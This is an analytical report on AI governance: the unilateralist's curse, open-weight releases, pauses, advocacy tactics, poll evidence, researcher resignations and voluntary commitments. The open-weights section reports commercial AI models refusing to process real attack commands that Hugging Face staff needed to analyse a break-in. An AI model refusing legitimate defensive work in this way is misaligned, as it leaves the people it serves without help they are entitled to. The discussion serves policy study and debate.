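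Most LEAP forecasts had fallen far short of the warnings from the heads of AI companies. Faster progress on benchmarks narrows that gap, but it doesn't show the warnings were right, because a system can do well on tests and still be unreliable at work. Nor does it show that the sceptics underestimate the risk of catastrophe, since they already expected very capable AI and doubted that it would kill everyone.

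Organisers can correct a consistent bias by comparing past forecasts with results and adjusting later forecasts to match. If a panel has repeatedly expected half the progress that occurred, they can reasonably expect more progress than its latest median forecast. Organisers can check forecasts of benchmark results within months, but they have no comparable record for forecasts of human extinction.

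## When one party can act against the judgement of the rest

Even a group that judges well can't prevent a mistake if each member is free to act alone. If five developers have trained similar models and four decide that publishing theirs would be too dangerous, the fifth can still publish, and the public then has such a model despite the others' caution.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead. This illustrates what they call the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many well-meaning parties can take a harmful step alone, such a step is taken too often. In a real example, the landowner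 Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting, as many other people could have done. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The unilateralist's curse can arise even when every party is careful and well-meaning. The party that acts is the one with the highest estimate of the benefits, and the highest of several honest estimates is usually too high. Bidders at auctions have a similar problem, because the winner is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

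In the model, an act has a true value that nobody knows. Each party's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and a party acts if its estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about two thirds of estimates fall within 1 of the true value.

If the true value is −1, a party acts only when its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. It correctly holds back the other 84%. All five parties hold back 42% of the time (0.84⁵), so at least one acts 58% of the time. A majority of the five favours the act only 3% of the time. With ten parties, at least one acts 82% of the time.

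The curse can also stop good acts when any party can veto them. If the true value of an act is +1, it goes ahead only when all five parties judge it to be good, which happens 42% of the time. Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Many vetoes serve national interests, but a member can also block a good resolution because it misjudges the effects.

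| Who decides | Harmful act (−1) goes ahead | Good act (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One party, for everyone | 16% | 84% |
| Any of five can act | 58% | Almost always |
| Any of five can block | Almost never | 42% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 97% |

The problem is therefore letting one party decide for the rest, whether by acting or by blocking. A veto can still be reasonable when a harmful act would be catastrophic. If harmful and good acts are equally common, and each party honestly misjudges either kind 16% of the time, a veto does better than a majority vote once a harmful act is more than about 18 times as bad as a missed good one.

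### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for people trying to serve the common good. When any one party could act or block action alone, each should become less willing to do so, enough that the unilateralist's curse would disappear if everyone followed the same rule.

The most direct approach is for the parties to share their estimates. If the five in the example averaged theirs, the average would wrongly favour the harmful act only about 1% of the time. But people with the same information may still disagree, and a party may not know who else could act. The parties could instead vote and accept the result. If they can't communicate, each can predict how the others would vote, and act only if it expects a majority in favour.

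The parties can also leave the decision to a law, a custom or an institution. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest party decide, would cut the chance of the harmful act from 58% to 16%. Scientific journals took a more sensible approach after two studies that some people thought could help in making biological weapons. They agreed to screen papers for material that others could misuse and to seek outside advice on it.

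A party that must decide alone can discount its own estimate. It should ask what the act is probably worth if its own estimate is the highest, because its decision changes the outcome only in that case. The evaluator in the previous section reasoned similarly when she considered the case where everyone else had approved. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the true values of possible acts follow a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of 1. They calculate that with two parties, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and that with four, each should act only if its estimate is above 1.

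With five parties, the best threshold is to act only on an estimate above about 1.1. If all five use it, the harmful act goes ahead 8% of the time and the good act 95%. But if only one uses it and the other four act on any estimate above zero, the harmful act still goes ahead 51% of the time.

### When the dissenter is right

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong to do so, and would have voted against it if asked. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds other examples of people who did good by defying those around them, such as Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman. It argues that loyalty, punishment and the wish to fit in already discourage people from acting alone, so a further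 rule in favour of conformity would mostly slow progress.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the times when acting alone succeeded better than the times when it failed. They also accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past. Societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them towards a better balance. That would not make the curse harmless in a field that rewards people for being first. In Ellsberg's case, the vote could include people outside the government, many of whom would have wanted to know.

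That last reply is useful, but it makes the principle much less definite, because a party can often change the answer by choosing who votes. Counting only those able to act also biases the vote, since some parties may lack the ability because they thought the act was a bad idea and never prepared for it. A developer that decided against building a dangerous model would then have no vote on whether others should publish theirs, and the people affected might have no vote either.

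The group may also have bad motives. As a commenter on the LessWrong essay points out, several officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers had taken part in what the papers revealed, so their silence was weak evidence about whether a leak would serve the public interest. In the model, everyone wants the common good. When that is false, the others' reluctance is weaker evidence that an act is harmful, though a party that expects to gain from acting should also trust its own judgement less.

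According to another comment, a majority may have taken its opinion from a single source, like the evaluators who all read one report. Shared errors make the curse milder but voting less useful. If the errors of any two parties in the example have a correlation of 0.5, somebody takes the harmful step 41% of the time instead of 58%, but a majority favours it 11% of the time instead of 3%. Bostrom and his co-authors want people who disagree with the group to comply but keep their own opinions, which preserves the independent judgement that makes voting useful.

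The principle should carry less weight when something else would catch a mistake. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, gives the example of a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The chemist should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to find such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three.

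### Publishing a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run, change and share it. The developer can't recall the copies. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable" after release. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) also calls release irreversible, although the company publishes weights itself.

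Open-weight release is close to the situation in the model, since one release is enough to make a capability public. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Anthropic argued in September 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyberattacks. Anthropic keeps its own weights private, but that did not prevent Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.3.

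Developers have a financial interest in whether models are released. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models, is chief executive of NVIDIA, which sells the chips that run them. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a company may withhold a model to protect its revenue, or publish one to undercut a competitor while other people suffer the misuse. Some releases that look like honest mistakes about the common good may therefore have been made for profit.

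A developer may argue that its release hardly matters because somebody else will soon publish a similar model. Open-weight models do follow closed ones quickly. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the leading open-weight models did about as well on cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But if every developer acts on this argument, together they bring about the releases they called inevitable. It is safer to ask what a release adds to the models already public, which may be a lot for the first developer to release such a model but little for the fifth.

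Withholding a model also delays some people more than others. With Commey's illustrative numbers, sophisticated attackers denied a model take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and ordinary defenders about 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of these attackers and 50% of the defenders would have one. Immediate release would give everyone the model, so it would help a larger share of the defenders, but it would also help casual attackers, who have almost no other way to get such a model. In Commey's simulations, each of four policies, from tightly controlled access to release with few restrictions, was best under some assumptions.

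The break-in at Hugging Face shows that releasing a model can have benefits that critics of the release might miss. When the company's staff tried to analyse the attack, commercial models refused to process the real attack commands, apparently because their safeguards treated the material as hostile. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model run on their own machines. If every developer had deferred to the most cautious one, the staff might have had no such model, although a provider could also arrange emergency access for identified defenders.

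Developers can make a release decision less final by releasing in stages. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing it in 2019, while Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing it in July 2026. Giving only selected defenders early access helps only if they put protections in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. In Commey's model, a six-month head start has about a 52% chance of working if, on average, defenders take half a year to put protections in place and attackers take 1.05 years to find a substitute.

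Nobody has the authority to decide for the whole world whether an open model should be released. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that American companies publish models on a schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation, in return for legal permission to cooperate on security. Evaluators in one country would then judge whether those models are safe. The unilateralist's curse would remain between countries, because the government with the most favourable view of a release is the most likely to allow it. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that China is encouraging open models while insisting on control, and has not decided how to balance the two.

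The case for a common limit is strongest where a mistake would do the most harm. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accepts that open weights have benefits, including for safety research, but calls it irresponsible to release a model that could help create weapons of mass destruction. The 18-to-1 calculation could justify even a veto for such models, if the parties could agree on which models these are.

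### Hazardous findings and public steps by advocates

A researcher who discovers something dangerous may be unable to consult everyone else who could publish it, because telling them would spread the discovery. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He kept it to himself at first, as other physicists may have done. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and told colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues don't claim to know whether he was wrong to speak, but his case fits the pattern in which the person who acts is the one with the highest estimate of the value of acting.

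An AI researcher might similarly find a cheap way to remove the safeguards from a popular open-weight model. With ordinary software, the researcher would tell the maker first and publish after the flaw was fixed. Here the maker can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded, so waiting may not make publication safe. The researcher could describe the general problem to a few people with different interests, without giving the method, and ask whether they would publish. The choice of people matters. In the case of research that made influenza viruses more dangerous, Armstrong criticises the scientists for relying on reviewers whose priorities were close to their own.

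A whole field can sometimes agree to wait. American microbiologists halted research on recombinant DNA in mid-1974, and the moratorium held until the Asilomar meeting months later. The agreement gave them time to compare their judgements before anyone took a step that the rest could not reverse.

Advocates can face the same choice. Suppose five groups are negotiating privately with a developer over outside audits, and each has a copy of the developer's draft offer. One group thinks the offer is a sham and wants to publish it to force a better one. The other four expect the developer to walk out if that happens. Any of the five could publish the draft, and nobody could make it secret again. The first group should treat the others' reluctance as evidence that it may be wrong, and press for a joint decision before publishing.

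It should give that evidence less weight if the other groups depend on the developer for money or access. A developer's employee who finds that the company has hidden a failed safety test is in a position more like Ellsberg's, since colleagues may stay silent out of fear and the people at risk have had no say. Ordinary public criticism is much less of a problem, because a group that attacks a plan in the press leaves the other groups free to defend it and keep negotiating.

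### Why one developer can't create a pause

A developer can publish its model weights without anyone else's agreement, but a joint pause requires other developers to take part. The economics of public goods helps explain this difference. A public good benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to provide it. How much everyone gets depends on the smallest contribution for some public goods and on the largest for others.

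Some global public goods depend on every country doing its part. The economist Scott Barrett, writing in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), calls these weakest-link goods. Smallpox eradication is an example. The campaign cost about $100 million and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, but a single country that failed to eliminate the disease could have ruined it. At the other extreme, single-best-effort goods need the work of only one country. Anomaly (2009), reviewing a later book by Barrett, gives the example of a missile system that could divert an asteroid.

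A reliable new test for dangerous abilities would be a single-best-effort good if the developer that invented it shared it with everyone. An open-weight release has the same structure, whether it does good or harm. A joint pause is a weakest-link good if one racing developer is enough to create the danger. If four developers would wait twelve months but the fifth would wait only one, frontier development resumes after one month.

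According to *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025), a party's best response in a weakest-link game is to match the lowest contribution among the others. Each party can therefore promise to wait as long as its least patient rival without risking being left behind. Weakest-link goods also seem easier for people to provide than other kinds. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) reported the least free riding when the smallest contribution decided the outcome, and the most when the largest did.

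Those results may be too encouraging for AI, because a developer that breaks a pause may gain a lead. The last country with smallpox had a strong reason to eliminate it, since it could then stop vaccinating, but the last developer to join a pause may do better by racing, as Alder did in the prisoner's dilemma. Not everyone has to join, though. Anomaly observes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little greenhouse gas to affect efforts against climate change, and a developer far behind the frontier can't end a pause either. But good open-weight models give such developers a better starting point, which could increase the number that must agree to a pause.

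The unilateralist's curse affects a joint pause even when every developer means well. If a pause is worth +1 and all five developers must agree to it, they start one only 42% of the time. If they do start one and resuming would be worth −1, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them wrongly decides to resume. A developer that follows the principle of conformity should therefore be slow to refuse a pause that the others support, and slow to leave one on its own judgement.

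The principle gives much less reason to avoid slowing down alone. A developer that slows down leaves its rivals free to carry on, and if it has misjudged the danger, it can speed up again, having lost time and perhaps customers.

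## How advocates influence legislators, companies and the public

Advocates can't compel anyone to act, so they have to influence what legislators or companies do. Each way of doing this depends on a testable claim about cause and effect.

| What advocates do | How it is supposed to work | What would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Inform legislators | A legislator who understands the danger will back measures against it | Legislators who receive the information take different positions from similar ones who don't |
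| Persuade voters | Voters ask for slower development, and politicians who want their votes respond | The issue changes how people vote, and legislators follow |
| Damage a company's reputation or recruitment | A company that looks reckless loses customers and staff, so it takes more care | The company changes a practice it would otherwise have kept |
| Use extreme demands or tactics | Other groups look reasonable by comparison | Support for moderate groups rises when people learn about extreme ones |

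### Getting a legislator's attention

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and a comparison group described only the think tank's background. The emails also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, according to the researchers' summary on the website The Living Library.

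Schiff and Schiff counted how often people in these offices clicked on a link, registered for a webinar or attended it. Expert information raised this engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, a difference small enough that they consider the two equally effective. These are relative increases, so if 50 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the plain email, 64 would have responded to expert information and 67 to a story. Ethics and competition worked equally well as themes. Engagement was greater in states with more professional legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy.

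An advocacy group without technical staff can get as much attention from legislators with a good story as a group of experts can with a fact sheet, though a legislator who clicks on a link hasn't committed to anything.

### Whose information changes a position

In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) tested whether expertise changes legislators' public positions. They ran four field experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. In the first, they randomly assigned 24 legislators to a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues, and he briefed 22 of them in person about pending bills. A member of the legislature's staff gave the same information to other legislators.

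The campaigner's briefings did not make legislators more likely to cosponsor the bills. The staff member's briefings raised cosponsorship by about 4 percentage points, after the researchers allowed for chance differences between the bills. In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators asking them to tweet their support for education funding. The emails had no detectable effect.

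These results don't prove that lobbying is useless. Email is a weak form of lobbying, and in the last experiment no legislator in either group tweeted, so a small effect would have been almost impossible to detect. None of the bills concerned AI. The comparison between the two messengers is more useful because both gave the same information. Camp and colleagues think legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than outside advocates. They also cite an experiment in which lobbyists changed legislators' positions by taking the legislators' staff to dinner, but not by meeting the staff in the capitol. Advocates may do better by informing the people a legislator already relies on.

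Specialists can also influence policy. In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Emanuel Adler studied the American strategists and scientists who developed the idea of nuclear arms control around 1960. They argued that hostile states could share an interest in stable deterrence. Missile defences could upset that stability, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. Adler calls such a group an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about how something works and what policy should follow.

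In Adler's account, some of these experts brought their ideas into the Kennedy administration as officials and advisers. Meetings between American and Soviet scientists then helped spread the ideas to Moscow. The two governments signed the treaty limiting missile defences in 1972, more than a decade after the process began.

Adler's account of where the idea came from is more convincing than his argument that the treaty depended on it. He studied one success, and both governments also had reasons to avoid an expensive race in missile defences. A better test would include expert networks that were just as well organised but failed. AI specialists may also find it harder to present a united position, since they disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is.

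Campaigners usually measure their progress with legislators by counting public endorsements. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a call by ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI did not choose at random which parliamentarians to approach, so some may have already held this view. Signing also does not oblige them to vote for a bill.

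### What voters say about the pace of AI

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar figure of 63%, although Pew also offered the answer "not sure", which 16% chose.

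Questions with only two answers produce larger majorities. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a poll from December 2025, 8 in 10 registered voters chose a careful approach that would manage the risks, and 2 in 10 chose rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) describes a poll in which 77% wanted businesses to get AI right even if progress was slower, but few people would choose the alternative, rushing and risking mistakes, on any subject.

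People can support slowing AI development without wanting to stop it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the issue, found that just under two thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that very few people wanted to stop AI development completely, and that most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. A politician could cite either poll to claim public support.

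Polls also differ on who is worried. The AP-NORC poll found more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or older, while Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* found that voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say that the use of AI was moving too fast. In a late spring poll by YouGov (2026), 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll that autumn, the figures were about three quarters and about half. AI may be turning into a party issue, though two polls by different organisations can't establish a trend. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) describes how early American AI policymaking, which had seemed bipartisan, became divided along party lines.

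Overall public opinion on AI has been fairly stable. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported in August 2023 that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, almost the same share as in 2023. Demand for regulation has grown slightly. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 74% of respondents thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. Most voters already wanted a slowdown in 2023, so public opinion alone can't explain why the heads of AI companies came to support one in September 2026.

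Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three online experiments (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms such as bias. This is evidence, at least for the public, against one objection to the 2023 pause letter, that talk of powerful digital minds draws attention away from present harms. The experiments measured concern soon after people read the headlines, but not how they later voted.

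### Why a majority may not change any votes

A legislator who wants to be re-elected cares how many people will change their vote because of an issue, which may be a small fraction of those with an opinion on it. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, of whom 64% think AI is developing too fast and 8% think it is developing too slowly. If 1% of the first group and 10% of the second would change their vote over this, a legislator who supports a slowdown would gain 640 votes and lose 800.

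If only 1% of people who think AI is moving too fast would vote on that view, persuading another 10,000 people would add only 100 votes. Raising the share to 2% among existing supporters would add 640. In this example, advocates gain more votes by making existing supporters care more strongly than by finding new ones.

Some polls suggest that voters already care about AI regulation. In a poll by the campaign group Demand Progress, 61% of Democratic voters and 68% of independents were less inclined to support Democrats in Congress who wanted to stop states regulating AI, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). But asking about a single issue makes that issue seem more important than it would be in an election, where voters also think about prices, health care and which party they dislike.

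Voters who do care about AI may not know whom to support. About 4 in 10 Americans in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI. When Fox News asked who should oversee the technology, 28% of voters chose the industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from a research centre at New York University, reports that politically engaged partisans have a stronger influence on what state lawmakers work on. A mild preference that most people share may therefore matter less than a strong one among party activists.

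### Money and the fight over state laws

Corporations, unions and interest groups spend over $3 billion a year on lobbying Congress, according to Camp and colleagues. Federal disclosures for 2025 put Meta's lobbying at about $26 million, which covers all its business, not just AI. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million.

Companies and investors have put larger sums into elections, funding both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours lighter regulation, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI rules.

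Spending is poor evidence of influence. Donors often support politicians who already agree with them, and Camp's experiments give some reason to doubt that lobbyists' information persuades many legislators. Money can still influence a legislator without changing her mind, because she may avoid a subject if she expects a well-funded opponent at the next election.

In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a proposal to ban states from regulating AI for ten years into a large budget bill. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ban. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed it, as did child-safety groups and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

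The advocates had won over fewer senators than that margin suggests. A compromise had just collapsed, and even Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the ban, voted to remove it. State officials also wanted to keep their power to make laws, whatever they thought about AI. Advocates for AI safety were on the winning side, but it is hard to say whether they changed the outcome.

The companies' allies then tried other ways to get the same result. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced a bill in September 2025 to temporarily ban state AI laws, and in December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court. Advocates who defeat a proposal once may have to keep defeating it, which favours whichever side can pay for a long campaign.

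### Whether extreme groups help moderate ones

An extreme group may make the rest of its movement look reasonable, or it may discredit the whole movement. Researchers call these the positive and negative radical flank effects. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested both effects in two online experiments with 2,772 people.

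In the second experiment, 1,656 participants first read about a climate group that wanted to end fossil fuel use either within a year or over 15 years. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. On a 100-point scale, average support for the moderate group was 73 among those who read about violent tactics and 69 among those who read about peaceful ones.

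The first experiment, about animal rights, had a similar result. The effect in both was small, about 0.14 standard deviations. The violent groups lost support, but the researchers found no loss of support for the wider cause. Support for the moderate group depended on the other group's tactics, and the other group's demands made no reliable difference.

Simpson and colleagues warn that their method favours a positive effect because participants read about the two groups one after the other, which makes the contrast obvious. In real politics, opponents of a movement may also persuade the public that its groups are all the same.

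In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in a real campaign. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. The researchers surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, according to Social Change Lab, which ran the survey. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

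An international climate summit took place at the same time as the protests, and there was no comparison group that had missed the protests. Social Change Lab replies that the summit should also have raised support for climate policies, but awareness of Just Stop Oil was linked only to support for Friends of the Earth. That makes a real effect more likely, but the lack of a link to policy support also makes the effect less useful to the movement. There were weak signs that people who already disliked moderate climate groups became less supportive of climate policies as they learned more about Just Stop Oil.

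Other experiments differ on whether extreme protest harms the cause as well as the activists. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six in which extreme protest made people identify less with the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two in which disruption harmed the activists' image, with no evidence that it harmed the cause. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found that a radical flank raised support for the moderates in one experiment, while in the other its only effect was to lower support for the radicals.

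AI protest groups have so far been small. PauseAI organises lawful demonstrations and lobbies politicians. Members of StopAI have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police have arrested several of them. In September 2025 protesters went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The experiments give little support to the idea that demanding a ban on superintelligence will make safety standards look moderate. Most groups that want a ban use petitions, briefings and peaceful protest, and in both experiments an extreme aim pursued by ordinary means did not reliably help the moderate group. Disruptive tactics might help, but the public would first have to know about both kinds of group and be able to tell them apart. More than 90% of British adults said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and Social Change Lab thinks the effect may work best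 in large movements of that kind. The public probably knows much less about AI groups, and an opponent could more easily present them all as a single group.

### When employees resign

Employees can pressure a company in ways outsiders can't, because they know what happens inside and the company needs their skills. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pre-training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reported.

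InfoCom reported that Coxon had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, and that he still thought its efforts were sincere. But he had concluded that no company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Another Anthropic researcher, who worked on safety, had left earlier in the year to pursue poetry, warning that the world was in danger.

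*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade at over 10%, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. He said Anthropic was doing its best but was not on track to solve superintelligence alignment. His reply is the only consequence that can be confidently attributed to the resignation, since he was answering Coxon. It is also stronger evidence than a similar statement from a campaigner, because it goes against his employer's commercial interest.

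Amodei published his essay calling for the industry to slow down four days after Coxon resigned, but the resignation may not have prompted it. Amodei had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, Anthropic's leaders had called for a slowdown several times, and a long essay with detailed proposals may well have been under way before Coxon left. Coxon himself credited the break-in at Hugging Face, which he thought had made pacing agreements between American companies more feasible, according to a Turkish translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. His departure could have affected the essay's timing or tone, but only people inside Anthropic would know.

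The posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), but polls do not show that they changed many minds about the pace of AI. In Pew's February poll, 63% of Americans thought the pace was too fast, compared with 64% in the AP-NORC poll published a month after the resignation, though the two questions were not identical.

Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reported that Coxon acknowledged his leaving would not by itself slow the race and urged researchers at the companies to demand different conditions. Resigning can even weaken the influence of cautious researchers within a company. If 30 of a company's 100 researchers would refuse to work on a model they considered unsafe, and 10 of them resign, the share who would refuse falls from 30% to 22%, and managers may find it easier to go ahead.

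The other 20 researchers have more influence if they can credibly threaten to leave together, since experienced researchers are hard to replace. But each of them has to know that the others would leave too, and a researcher who asks colleagues about it at work risks her job before she has an answer.

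## Promises between developers and how they are checked

Developers who promise to hold back need confidence that their rivals will do the same, just as researchers who threaten to resign together need confidence that their colleagues will follow through. Rivals may have a lot to gain from breaking their word, so a promise provides that confidence only if it is clear, breaking it would seriously hurt the company, and outsiders can check whether the company keeps it.

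### Three kinds of commitment

A unilateral commitment binds the developer that makes it, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic made one in September 2026 when it promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. A joint commitment is a promise that several developers make together, as six companies did when they signed an accord at the White House later that month. A conditional commitment binds a developer only if other named parties also act. For example, a developer might promise to delay its next model by three months if a named rival does the same.

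A unilateral commitment is credible when outsiders would find out if the developer broke it, and when breaking it would hurt the developer more than keeping it. For example, staff might leave, customers might switch to a competitor or a regulator might impose a fine. Signatories to a joint commitment also need to be able to check on one another, because each has less reason to comply if it suspects the others of cheating.

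Both sides of a conditional commitment have to be able to tell whether its condition holds. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) cites this promise as a step companies can take against racing. But the charter leaves the details to later agreements, so a rival can't know in advance whether it would qualify.

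### How much trust a promise needs

Askell and colleagues derive their five factors from a single inequality. Alder believes that Birch will hold back with probability *p*. Alder gets *a* if both hold back, *b* if it holds back alone, *c* if it races alone and *d* if both race. It should hold back if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Trust is *p*, and each other factor changes one of the payoffs. In the assurance game from the first section, *a* is 3, *b* is 0, and *c* and *d* are both 2, so Alder needs *p* above two thirds. Raising *a* or *b* by one point, or lowering *c* or *d* by one point, reduces that threshold to one half.

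| Factor | Change in the example | Trust Alder needs | What could cause the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 67% | |
| Shared upside | *a* rises from 3 to 4 | 50% | Customers pay more for safer systems |
| Low exposure | *b* rises from 0 to 1 | 50% | The safety measure is short or cheap |
| Low advantage | *c* falls from 2 to 1 | 50% | Customers avoid a company that cut corners |
| Shared downside | *d* falls from 2 to 1 | 50% | Accidents damage the whole industry |

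The four effects are equal only because of the numbers in this example. A fine of 1 for racing would lower both *c* and *d*, and Alder would then need only 33% trust.

When Birch can see Alder's choice before making its own, trusting Birch means judging both how likely it is to hold back if Alder does and how likely it is to race if Alder races. This gives conditional promises an advantage over unconditional ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, Alder would still race if Birch promised to hold back whatever happened. But if Birch will race if Alder races, and has a 90% chance of holding back if Alder holds back, then holding back is worth 2.7 to Alder on average and racing is worth 2.

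Askell and colleagues add that trust and distrust both tend to reinforce themselves. When one company visibly shows restraint, another is more likely to do the same, and a suspected breach can start a cycle of retaliation. Some forgiveness helps because a company may have misread what its rival did. Such misreadings are more common under vague agreements, where it is unclear what counts as a breach.

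### What companies did with earlier promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, on matters such as testing models, sharing information about risks and labelling AI-generated media. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the text of those commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point on a question if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed the answer was yes.

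The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had joined a year after the first signatories, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have acted on its commitments, because only one of the eight required public reporting and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their security. Several signatories mostly don't develop models, so the promise about weights hardly applied to them. A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed anything, because a company might have tested its models anyway.

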